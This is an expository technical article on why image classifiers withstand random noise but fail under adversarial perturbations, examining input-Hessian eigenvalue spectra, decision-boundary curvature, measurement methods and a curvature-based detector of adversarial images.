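# Why neural networks withstand random noise but fail under small structured perturbations: the eigenvalues of the Hessian

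## Random noise, adversarial perturbations and the Hessian

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model change its answer. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and most research on it since then has concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". The change can be too small for a person to see. Yet random noise of the same size or larger usually does not change the network's answer.

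One common explanation for why networks withstand random noise but fail under adversarial perturbations relies on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply a function bends in each direction. The argument goes that the function the network computes hardly bends in most directions around an image, so random noise does no harm, but it bends sharply in a few directions, and the network is vulnerable to perturbations along them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020), a review of the field, presents this argument in a few sentences. Whether it holds depends a good deal on which function's Hessian is taken, and with respect to which variables.

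### What a classifier computes

To the network, a picture is a list of numbers. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so an input x is a point in a space of D = 3,072 dimensions. The network turns x into one score per class, z₁ to z₁₀. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A further function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities:

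p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The exponential keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also gets the highest probability from the softmax. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal parameters, to lower a loss. For classifiers the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class y. The loss is 0.01 when this probability is 0.99, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

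The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. For a correct class i and a rival j, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss et al., 2026) describes it as the set where the difference F = z_i − z_j equals zero. The minimal adversarial perturbation of x is the shortest vector r for which x + r receives a different label, and its length is the distance from x to the boundary. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network of realistic size, because the search space has thousands of dimensions and the function has many local optima. Attack algorithms approximate it by searching for short perturbations that change the label, but a weak algorithm may miss shorter ones or find none. Published distances to the boundary are therefore upper bounds.

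### Perturbations drawn at random and perturbations found by search

Random noise is chosen without regard to the picture or the network, for example by drawing an independent Gaussian number for each of the 3,072 inputs. An attacker instead uses optimisation to find a perturbation that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, a widely used attack, computes which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, reduces the perturbation if it exceeds the permitted size, and repeats, typically ten or twenty times.

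Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, treat random noise and adversarial perturbations as cases of one problem that differ only in the number of directions available. They look for the shortest perturbation within an m-dimensional subspace that changes the label. If the subspace is the whole input space, this is the minimal adversarial perturbation. If it is a line in a random direction, the length of the perturbation measures the classifier's robustness to random noise.

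*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, measures the effects of both random noise and adversarial perturbations on a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The network classifies 94.85% of clean test images correctly. Under uniform noise of at most 8/255 per input value, about 3% of the brightness range, its correct answers stayed correct 97.64% of the time. When an attacker chose the perturbation under the same limit, accuracy fell to 0.0% against three of the four attacks tested and to 0.01% against the weakest, ten steps of projected gradient descent.

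The noise figure covers only images that the network classified correctly without noise, while the attack figure covers the whole test set. Over the whole test set, the noise figure would be about 92.6%, so the contrast is almost as large. The attack can also be somewhat larger than the noise, because the limit applies to each input value separately and an attack can push every value to the limit, while uniform noise mostly stays inside it. The noise has a Euclidean length of about 1.0, and the attack at most 1.74. But Zhang and colleagues also tried noise of up to 0.08 per value, which has a Euclidean length of about 2.6, longer than any attack within the 8/255 limit. The network's accuracy on the images it had originally classified correctly was still 76.19%. The difference must therefore come from the direction of the perturbations rather than their size.

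Researchers still disagree about why such directions exist, and curvature is one of many proposed explanations. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from a larger CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, and called the geometric reasons for its fragility "mysterious". They list several proposals, including the near-linearity of networks, their reliance on predictive features that small changes can upset, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They also propose that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a single class extends in nearly all of the 3,072 dimensions, so that every image lies close to it.

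### Slope, curvature and the second-order expansion

For a small perturbation r, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss near x:

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient, a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each input value of a CIFAR-10 image. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The product g·r is the sum of each slope times the corresponding part of the perturbation. H is the Hessian, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along input i changes as input j increases. It has one entry for each pair of inputs, or about 9.4 million in total.

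The Hessian H is too large to read directly, but its eigenvectors and eigenvalues summarise it. An eigenvector is a direction v that H only scales, Hv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has D eigenvectors at right angles to one another, all with real eigenvalues. A step of length t along v adds ½λt² to the loss, in addition to the slope's contribution. If λ is large, v is a curved direction, along which the loss bends upwards for positive λ and downwards for negative λ. If λ is near zero, v is a flat direction, along which the loss runs almost straight. The sorted list of all D eigenvalues is called the spectrum, or curvature profile. For a step in any other direction, the curvature is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squares of the step's components along the eigenvectors.

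A network with three inputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose the gradient is zero, the eigenvectors lie along the three axes, and the eigenvalues are 4, 0 and 0. The expansion then gives a rise of ½ · 4 · r₁² = 2r₁², where r₁ is the movement along axis 1.

- A step of length 1 along axis 1 raises the loss by 2.
- A step of length 1 along axis 2 or axis 3 leaves it unchanged.
- A step of length 1 along the diagonal moves each input by 1/√3, or 0.577, and raises the loss by 2 · ⅓ = 0.67.

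A rise of 2 along the diagonal requires a step to (1, 1, 1), which has length 1.73. A random direction does no better than the diagonal on average, since the squares of its three components average one third each. With 3,072 inputs and still only one eigenvalue of 4, the average rise for a random step of length 1 drops to 2/3,072, or 0.00065, while someone who knows the curved direction still gets 2.

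The slope can also produce this pattern without curvature. If all three eigenvalues are zero and the gradient is (2, 0, 0), a step of length 1 along axis 1 again raises the loss by 2, a step along axis 2 or 3 again leaves it unchanged, and a step along the diagonal raises it by 2/√3 = 1.15. In 3,072 dimensions, the diagonal step would raise it by 0.036. Half of all random directions lower the loss, because reversing a step reverses the effect of the slope but not that of curvature. A linear function can therefore resist random noise and still be vulnerable in one direction, along its gradient.

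The slope term grows in proportion to t and the curvature term in proportion to t², so which one matters more depends on the step length t. If axis 1 has a slope of 2 and an eigenvalue of 4, the two terms are equal at t = 1, but at t = 0.1 the slope contributes 0.2 and the curvature only 0.02. To judge whether a large eigenvalue matters, one therefore has to compare the curvature term with the slope term at the step length that real attacks use.

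The expansion also assumes that the function has second derivatives. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their logits are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero within each piece and undefined at the boundaries between pieces. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a smooth function approximates the network well at a scale somewhat coarser than the pieces. Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the ReLU with a twice-differentiable function, which changed the accuracies very little.

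### Three kinds of curvature

Writers on this subject use "curvature" for at least three different things, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

The input Hessian of the loss is the H of the expansion above. For a squared-error loss, *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) splits it into two terms, one from the curvature of the model's output and one from the product of the output's gradient with itself. The gradient term remains even when the output is linear in the input, and the same is true for cross-entropy. For a two-class classifier with a linear logit difference F = w·x + b, the input Hessian of the loss is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the probability of the correct class. This matrix has one positive eigenvalue, along w, and the rest are zero. The positive eigenvalue comes entirely from the gradient of F, since F has no curvature, so the spectrum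 alone cannot show whether the logits are curved. For this reason, some researchers study the input Hessian of F instead, which is zero everywhere in this example.

At any point on the decision boundary, D − 1 perpendicular directions run along the surface, and the principal curvatures measure how much the boundary bends in each. In the linear example, the boundary is flat and all the curvatures are zero. For the general case, Paiton and colleagues derive the curvatures from the Hessian of F, restricted to directions along the boundary and divided by the length of F's gradient. Doubling every logit doesn't move the boundary, and it doubles both the Hessian and the gradient of F, so the curvatures stay the same, but the input Hessian of the loss changes. Researchers also usually measure the input Hessian at the picture itself and the principal curvatures at the boundary some distance away.

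The weight Hessian holds the pictures fixed and differentiates the training loss with respect to the network's weights. A ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights, so this matrix is far larger than the other two. Its spectrum looks deceptively familiar, with a minority of large eigenvalues and most near zero. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a network trained on CIFAR-10 and separates about 900 leading eigenvalues from the rest. It traces the small ones to weight changes that nearly cancel one another out, and to input directions in which the training images scarcely vary. This flatness means that one can alter the weights in many ways without changing what the network computes on its data, but it does not by itself show how the network responds to noise in a picture.

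The curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is related to its curvature with respect to the inputs, but only under certain conditions. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, observe that researchers often study the two separately. They argue that training with a larger learning rate, which favours flatter regions of weight space, also tends to lower the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Their proof assumes that training has nearly converged, that the loss is smooth, and that a certain ratio of activations to weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. They focus on the stability of attributions, which are maps of the pixels that influenced a decision, and a stable map does not guarantee a stable label. From here on, "Hessian" means the input Hessian unless stated otherwise.

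### The explanation as the 2020 review gave it

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues study the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, and remark that the same findings hold for the logits. Most of its eigenvalues are zero, and only a few directions are highly curved. They reason that the network therefore behaves like a linear classifier along most random directions, and so withstands random noise as linear classifiers do. They attribute its vulnerability to many adversarial attacks to the highly curved directions. In their example, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loss curves strongly in certain directions after standard training and far less after adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed to raise the loss.

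Flatness alone does not explain why networks withstand random noise. Near-zero eigenvalues only establish that the network is almost linear in most directions. The protection comes from a separate property of linear classifiers, whose tolerance of random noise, relative to their distance from the boundary, grows with the number of inputs. According to the same pages of the review, the minimal adversarial perturbation in most networks points nearly along the gradient, mostly because the higher-order terms of the expansion are small. If those terms are small at the length of a typical attack, the slope accounts for most of the attack's effect, and it is hard to see how curvature could be the main cause of the vulnerability.

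The paper acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote that restricts the claim considerably. The footnote says that, for classifiers in general, a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because how easily a classifier can be fooled at a given input depends on the distance to the boundary, "and not the shape of it". A perturbation of length 0.1 can reach a flat boundary 0.1 away from a picture, but no perturbation shorter than 5 can reach a sharply curved boundary whose nearest point is 5 away. For neural networks in particular, the footnote says there "seems" to be a correlation between the directions in which the loss is curved and the directions in which attacks succeed. This is weaker than the claim in the main text that curvature explains fragility.

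The explanation contains two claims, that flatness in most directions explains robustness to noise and that the few curved directions explain fragility under attack. A linear classifier with its boundary close to the data satisfies the first claim but is a counterexample to the second, at least as a general rule, because its logits have no curved directions and a short step along the gradient still makes it misclassify.

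The claims about noise and attacks need different evidence. For noise, one can use the measured gradient and spectrum to predict how much a random perturbation should raise the loss, then compare that with the measured increase. For attacks, a stronger test would reduce the curvature while holding the slope fixed and check whether the boundary moves away from the data. Finding that successful perturbations lie along curved directions is not enough, because the two-class example shows that the slope alone can produce a large eigenvalue in the gradient direction. Adversarial training does not isolate curvature, because it may also lower the slope. If it does, either change could explain the flatter loss in the review's illustration.

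## Measuring the eigenvalues in input space

The input Hessian for a small CIFAR-10 picture has 9.4 million entries. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for networks trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. Researchers usually multiply a matrix of that size by chosen vectors and work out the eigenvalues from the products, which takes much less computation than writing out the whole matrix.

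### Hessian-vector products

The product Hz is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves in the direction z. Two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hz ≈ (∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)) / h

In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this formula to measure the spectrum of a ResNet-18. The number h sets how far apart the two points are. The earlier network with three inputs and eigenvalues 4, 0 and 0 has gradient (4r₁, 0, 0) at (r₁, r₂, r₃). With h = 0.1 and z = (1, 1, 1), the gradient changes from (0, 0, 0) to (0.4, 0, 0), and dividing by 0.1 gives (4, 0, 0). This equals Hz exactly because the loss is quadratic. For a real network, the result is approximate and depends on h.

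Software can also compute the product Hv without a step h. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed vector v to get a single number, then differentiates that number to get Hv. *Hessian Surgery* (2026), which uses this method on a network's weights, reports that each product takes two backward passes through the network and as much memory as a single gradient. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and a batch of 128 images, one product took about five seconds on an Apple processor. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) applies the same idea to the input Hessian of images with 3,072 values. It studies data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training images, and compares the top eigenvectors with that pattern.

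### From products to eigenvalues

Multiplying H by each of the 3,072 unit vectors gives the full matrix one column at a time, and a standard routine can then compute all its eigenvalues. This is practical for a few hundred CIFAR-10 images but not for ImageNet photographs. Methods that need less computation find only part of the spectrum.

Power iteration finds the most curved direction. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along every eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue comes to dominate. If the two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 3, the second component shrinks by a quarter relative to the first in every round, and after ten rounds their ratio is about 6% of its initial value. For the final vector v, vᵀHv gives the eigenvalue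 with its sign.

The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same products. It keeps the whole sequence v, Hv, H²v, ... and turns it into a set of perpendicular unit vectors. Within the space these vectors span, H reduces to a small matrix, 50 by 50 after 50 products, with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and right beside it. The extreme eigenvalues of the small matrix soon come close to those of H, while the ones in the middle take far longer. Lanczos is therefore well suited to finding the few large eigenvalues of a spectrum when most of the others are near zero. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) used it to find the top 50 eigenvalues of a ResNet-34's weight Hessian, allowing up to 500 iterations.

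Random vectors can also be used to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the trace of H. If each entry of v is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, the average of vᵀHv is the trace, because the squared entries of v are all 1 and the terms that multiply two different entries average to zero. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* averages over 100 such vectors. If v is instead a random vector of length 1, the average is the trace divided by D, which is the mean eigenvalue.

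Positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace, so a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 4, one of −4 and 3,070 zeros has the same trace as a spectrum of all zeros. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore also average the squared length of Hz over Gaussian vectors z, which gives the sum of the squared eigenvalues, 32 in this example. For a given trace, this sum is also larger when the curvature is concentrated in a few directions. A spectrum with one eigenvalue of 4 and 3,071 zeros has the same trace as one with 3,072 eigenvalues of about 0.0013, but their sums of squares are 16 and about 0.005.

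### Choosing the step h

In a ReLU network, the exact second derivatives of the logits are useless for this purpose because they are zero almost everywhere. The second derivatives of the loss are not zero, because the softmax is curved. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore compute their attributions from log-probabilities, which lets them get nonzero second derivatives from ReLU networks without swapping in a smoother function at test time.

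But for a ReLU network, this exact Hessian contains only the curvature that comes from the softmax. If J is the matrix of the logits' gradients and p is the vector of probabilities, the Hessian equals Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. With ten classes, it has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues out of 3,072, and none of them is negative. Its spectrum would therefore look sparse however sharply the logits bent between linear pieces.

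Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues choose a finite h for this reason. The two gradients then come from points that may lie in different linear pieces, and their difference reflects the change in slope between those pieces. They argue that this difference is also more relevant, since an adversarial perturbation has a certain length and curvature in an infinitely small neighbourhood of the image may have little to do with it. Within one linear piece the cross-entropy is convex, so negative curvature can only appear when the step crosses into another piece.

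The price is that the answer depends on h. Suppose a function of one input has slope 0 up to x = 0.1 and slope 1 beyond it. Measured from x = 0, its curvature comes out as follows:

- With h = 0.05, both gradients are 0, and so is the curvature.
- With h = 0.2, the curvature is 1/0.2 = 5.
- With h = 1, it is 1, and with h = 10 it is 0.1.

None of these is the true value, because a single kink has no curvature in the ordinary sense. With many small kinks, different step sizes can give the same curvature. If the slope rises by 0.01 at x = 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on, then h = 0.1 crosses ten kinks and h = 1 crosses a hundred, and both give a curvature of 1. Only a step too short to reach the first kink gives 0. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rely on a smooth approximation, and so assume that real networks resemble the function with many small kinks. One can check this by measuring the curvature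 at several values of h and looking for a range over which it hardly changes.

With a finite step h, the formula returns the average Hessian along the segment from x to x + hz, multiplied by z. This average differs slightly for each direction z, but Lanczos and power iteration assume a single symmetric matrix. Their results are therefore only approximately eigenvalues, and the approximation gets worse as h grows.

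The eigenvalues of the input Hessian also depend on the pixel scale. They measure change in loss per squared length, so rescaling the pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 divides them by 255², or about 65,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say only that the step length h was finite when they measured their profiles. For a training method in the same paper, they give h as 1.5 and the pixel range as 0–255. On that scale, a step of 1.5 is tiny next to the attack in their main test, which can change each value by up to 8 and so reach a length of 443. If h referred to pixels between 0 and 1, the lengths would be 1.5 and 1.74, and the step would cover most of the attack's range. Comparing slope and curvature at the length of an attack requires a step about that long.

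### The curvature of the decision boundary

The principal curvatures require one more step. Let F be the difference between two logits and H its input Hessian, both taken at a point on the boundary, where F = 0. The gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary there. A short step of length t along the boundary's tangent, in a direction v of length 1, changes F by about ½t²vᵀHv, because the slope along the tangent is zero. To get back to F = 0, one has to move perpendicular to the tangent by that amount divided by ‖∇F‖, the length of the gradient. So the boundary departs from its tangent by ½κt², where

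κ = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

is its curvature in the direction v. A curvature of κ corresponds to a circle of radius 1/κ.

To get all the principal curvatures at once, one removes the perpendicular direction from H. If u = ∇F/‖∇F‖ is the perpendicular vector of length 1, the matrix P = I − uuᵀ leaves every tangent direction unchanged and turns u into zero. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of

PHP / ‖∇F‖

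on the tangent space, which has D − 1 dimensions. The full matrix has D eigenvalues, and the extra one is a zero that belongs to u and describes nothing about the boundary.

Paiton and colleagues consider the earlier versions of this formula wrong, including the one above, which comes from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, and one from Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis. Their own method solves F = 0 for one of the inputs, treats the boundary as the graph of a function of the remaining D − 1, and computes the curvature of that graph. They test the formulas on spheres, because the principal curvatures of a sphere of radius R are all known to be 1/R. For spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, with radii of 0.1, 1 and 10, they report the average difference between each formula's eigenvalues and 1/R. The error of their own method is zero up to rounding, while the error of Poole and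 colleagues' formula ranges from 0.01 to 5.

The formula of Poole and colleagues can be checked by hand on a sphere. For F = xᵀx, the gradient is 2x, with length 2R, and the Hessian is twice the identity matrix. The formula gives 2P/2R = P/R, which has D − 1 eigenvalues of exactly 1/R and one zero. The zero differs from the sphere's curvature by 1/R, so the average error over all D eigenvalues is 1/(DR). This is 5 in two dimensions with a radius of 0.1, and 0.01 in ten dimensions with a radius of 10. All nine errors that Paiton and colleagues list for this formula match 1/(DR), so the whole error comes from the extra zero, and the formula gets every curvature of the sphere right. With 3,072 inputs and a radius of 1, the error would be 0.0003.

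Paiton and colleagues know that the number of eigenvalues differs but average over all of them anyway. Their method is correct, but so is the older formula, which projects the Hessian, once the zero eigenvalue is discarded. They argue that the projection uses the normal to the graph of F instead of the normal to the boundary, but ∇F is normal to the boundary, and for directions along the boundary their derivation gives the same expression up to sign.

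Their criticism of the thesis has more substance. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) defines the projector as P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without dividing the gradient by its length. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) uses the same formula. This matrix leaves the tangent directions unchanged, but it multiplies the perpendicular direction by 1 − ‖∇F‖², which is zero only if the gradient has length 1. On a sphere of radius 1 the gradient has length 2, so the factor is −3. Since P appears twice, this produces a false eigenvalue of 9 alongside the true ones of 1. On less symmetrical surfaces, the perpendicular direction also mixes with the tangent ones and can shift their eigenvalues.

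It is hard to tell whether the missing division affected any published measurement. It may be missing only from the printed formula and not from the code, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier works may have computed the right curvature in their own setting. Both works also print the correct formula for a single tangent direction, κ = vᵀHv/‖∇F‖.

### Measured profiles

There are three main sets of measurements on normally trained networks. They differ in which matrix the researchers used and where they evaluated it.

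| Measurement | Networks and data | Matrix | Where | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues, 2017 | LeNet and NiN, CIFAR-10 | Boundary curvature | Nearest boundary point found | 1,000 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Hessian of the loss | At the image | 100 |
| Paiton and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Boundary curvature | Boundary points in ten adversarial directions per image | 50 |

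LeNet and NiN ("Network in Network") are small convolutional networks. For each of 1,000 random validation images, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label and computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point where the perturbation met it. They sorted the curvatures at each point and averaged the sorted lists. For both networks, the large majority were approximately zero, and the rest were clearly positive or negative. In Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis, the curvature axis of the same plot runs from −0.04 to 0.02. Both networks are old and weak. A LeNet used elsewhere in the thesis classified 78.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

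In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the eigenvalues for the loss itself, on a stronger network. For both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they computed all 3,072 eigenvalues for each of 100 random test images, using finite differences of gradients, and averaged the sorted lists. They call the resulting profiles "very sparse", with only a few large eigenvalues. The eigenvalue axis of the plot extends to 4 for CIFAR-10 and to 1.5 for SVHN.

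These spectra are the best direct support for the picture in the 2020 review. However, a large eigenvalue of the loss Hessian may come from the slope of the logits rather than their curvature, as it did for the linear classifier with its single positive eigenvalue. The boundary measurements avoid this problem because steep logits alone do not bend the boundary. LeNet and NiN also have a few strongly curved directions at the boundary, which shows that their logits are curved.

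An average profile gives little information about individual images. If a tenth of the images had ten times the curvature of the others, they would account for more than half of the average, and a typical image would have less curvature than the plot suggests. Neither paper's main plot shows how much the curvature varies between images.

Paiton and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that classifies 95.25% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, with the smooth activation function in place of the ReLU. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on, up to ten directions. They call the span of these directions an adversarial subspace. To measure curvature within it, they restricted the boundary's curvature matrix to those directions, giving a matrix small enough to diagonalise directly. For comparison, they did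 the same with subspaces spanned by random directions.

In the full input space, they found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point. Curvatures were notably larger in the adversarial subspaces than in the random ones. WideResNet-70, a wider and deeper network, gave largely the same result, although the computation required limited that test to ten images and eight directions per image. The mean curvature was also smaller at boundary points between two test images than at those between a test image and an adversarial one.

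Curvature can be low in random subspaces even if most eigenvalues are far from zero, because the curvature along a random direction is an average over the whole spectrum, in which positive and negative values cancel. Suppose half of the 3,071 principal curvatures were +1 and the other half −1. The boundary would be strongly curved in every principal direction, but the curvature along a random direction would typically be only about 0.03 in magnitude. If ten of them were 1 and the rest zero, the curvature along a random direction would be about 0.003. Both boundaries are nearly flat along random directions, and distinguishing them requires the full list of eigenvalues. The contrast with the adversarial subspaces is more informative, because it shows that short perturbations lead to places and directions where the curvature is far from typical.

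All these profiles come from convolutional networks. For vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, the nearest evidence is indirect. Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the small perturbation that most changes the gradient's direction. Their measure of this change can reach about 2 and grows with the curvature of the log-probabilities relative to their slope. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.61 ± 0.5 for a ResNet-50 and 0.11 ± 0.1 for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer that they had modified to use ReLUs. Neither network had special regularisation. This suggests that the transformer's output is closer to linear near the images, but the transformer was also less accurate, at 67% against 77%. The measure also covers only the worst direction, so it can't be used to tell how many directions are curved. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral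 Priors* (2026) reports the largest Hessian eigenvalues of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, but with respect to the weights of their attention layers rather than the input.

### The bias towards negative curvature

The boundary profiles of LeNet and NiN show more negative curvature than positive. The sign depends on a convention, because swapping the two logits in F reverses the sign of every curvature without moving the boundary. From here on, curvature is positive where the boundary curves towards the picture, like a bowl with the picture inside it, and negative where it curves away. The formula PHP/‖∇F‖ gives these signs when F is the rival class's logit minus the predicted class's logit.

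Near a natural image, the boundary mostly curves away from the image. The rival class's region bulges towards the image like a blunt dome, and the nearest boundary point is close to the top. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) reports this bias consistently across different images, for both LeNet and NiN, and on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Paiton and colleagues (2026) also found that the mean curvature of a ResNet-50 tended to be negative, both in the full input space and within the adversarial subspaces.

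Part of the bias may come from measuring at the nearest boundary point. As Paiton and colleagues note, the curvature there can be positive only if its radius is larger than the distance to the picture. If the boundary curved more tightly around the picture, another part of it would be closer than the nearest point. For a boundary 0.1 away, no principal curvature at the nearest point can exceed 10, but nothing limits how negative one can be. This limit could tilt a profile towards negative values even if positive and negative curvatures were balanced over the boundary as a whole. It would explain little of the measured bias if the positive curvatures all stayed far below it.

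The boundary can curl away from all images, even though a surface that curls away from a point on one side curls towards a point on the other. In a footnote to the thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli explains that natural images are so sparse in a space of thousands of dimensions that no two of them lie on opposite sides of the same stretch of boundary.

### Detecting adversarial inputs by their curvature

An adversarial image lies just across the boundary from the original natural image, next to the boundary point closest to the original. This puts it inside the dome, where the boundary curves towards it. The mean curvature near it should therefore be positive, whereas it was negative near the original. Fawzi and colleagues used this change of sign to detect adversarial images.

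For each rival class, the detector draws random vectors v of length 1 and averages vᵀPHPv/‖∇F‖ to estimate the mean eigenvalue, as described earlier. It then averages these estimates over the rival classes. If the result is above a threshold, the detector classifies the image as perturbed and takes the rival class with the highest positive curvature as the original label. To save time, it computes the derivatives at the image itself rather than at the boundary, which is assumed to be very near. It requires no training on adversarial images.

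On CIFAR-10, the mean curvature at the boundary had the expected sign for 97% of natural images and 96% of perturbed ones with LeNet, and for 94% and 93% with NiN. In the paper's text, the expected sign is negative for natural images and positive for perturbed ones. The table reporting these percentages reverses the signs, and the thesis repeats the table unchanged. The order of the logits may explain the discrepancy, since the paper defines F as the predicted class's logit minus the rival's, while the detector's algorithm uses the reverse. The two groups separate equally well under either labelling.

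The full detector was then tested on three ImageNet networks with perturbations from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. With the best threshold, the detector was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. With a threshold of zero, it recovered the original label of 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

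The detector's accuracy fell when the same GoogLeNet perturbations were two and five times as long. The paper attributes this drop to the detector's reliance on local geometry. DeepFool moves an image barely across the boundary, so the curvature at the image approximates the curvature at the boundary fairly well. A perturbation five times as long carries the image well past the boundary, where the Hessian may describe a different part of the function. The paper suggests combining the method with other detectors, which have the most trouble with very small perturbations.

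The accuracy figures are limited evidence about curvature for two reasons. The printed algorithm leaves the projector unnormalised. If the code did too, the average includes the false eigenvalue along the gradient, and the detector would be responding partly to something other than the bending of the boundary. The perturbations also came from an attack designed without knowledge of the detector. An attacker who knew about it could make the perturbation somewhat longer, which was enough to weaken the detector in the paper's own test.

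## Why most eigenvalues are close to zero

The measured profiles have a few large eigenvalues and thousands of small ones. This is partly because a classifier with ten classes reduces 3,072 inputs to ten scores, so the softmax can curve the loss in only a few directions, whatever the network has learned. But the decision boundaries of trained networks are also flat in most directions, and the softmax doesn't affect the shape of a boundary. The most likely explanation for this flatness is the training images.

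### Splitting the Hessian

For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss is −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)). Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is the error p_k − y_k, where p_k is the probability the network gives class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the error for that class is −0.1, and the errors for the other nine are their probabilities, which add up to 0.1.

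Let J again be the matrix of the logits' gradients (their Jacobian), with one row per class. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

g = Jᵀ(p − y)

Both J and p change as the input moves, so differentiating once more gives two terms:

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k

Here diag(p) is a ten-by-ten matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal, and ∇²z_k is the input Hessian of the logit z_k. The term with J comes from the softmax, because changing the logits changes the probabilities and therefore the errors, even if every logit is a linear function of the input. The sum over k comes from the curvature of the logits and is zero if they are linear. It weights each logit's Hessian by the error for that class, so it also shrinks when the network is confident and correct. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99, no weight is larger than 0.01 in absolute value.

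The softmax term has a simple meaning along any single direction v of length 1. Write s_k for the slope of logit k along v. The term then adds a curvature of

Σ_k p_k s_k² − (Σ_k p_k s_k)²

which is the variance of the ten slopes, weighted by the class probabilities. A variance is never negative, so this term has no negative eigenvalues. And because the softmax gives every class a probability above zero, the variance is zero only if all ten logits change at the same rate, in which case the probabilities do not change at all.

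### At most nine non-zero eigenvalues

A direction is flat in the softmax term when z₁ to z₁₀ all have the same slope along it. This condition gives nine linear equations in 3,072 unknowns, which have at least 3,063 perpendicular solutions, so the softmax term has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues on CIFAR-10. The other term is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the exact Hessian has the same limit there. By the same count, at most 99 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, and at most 999 of 150,528 for ImageNet.

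Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, proved that the exact Hessian of a ReLU network has no negative eigenvalues. They warn that this does not make the loss convex, because the second derivatives do not reflect the bends between linear pieces. Their upper bound on the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the number of classes, which is one higher than necessary.

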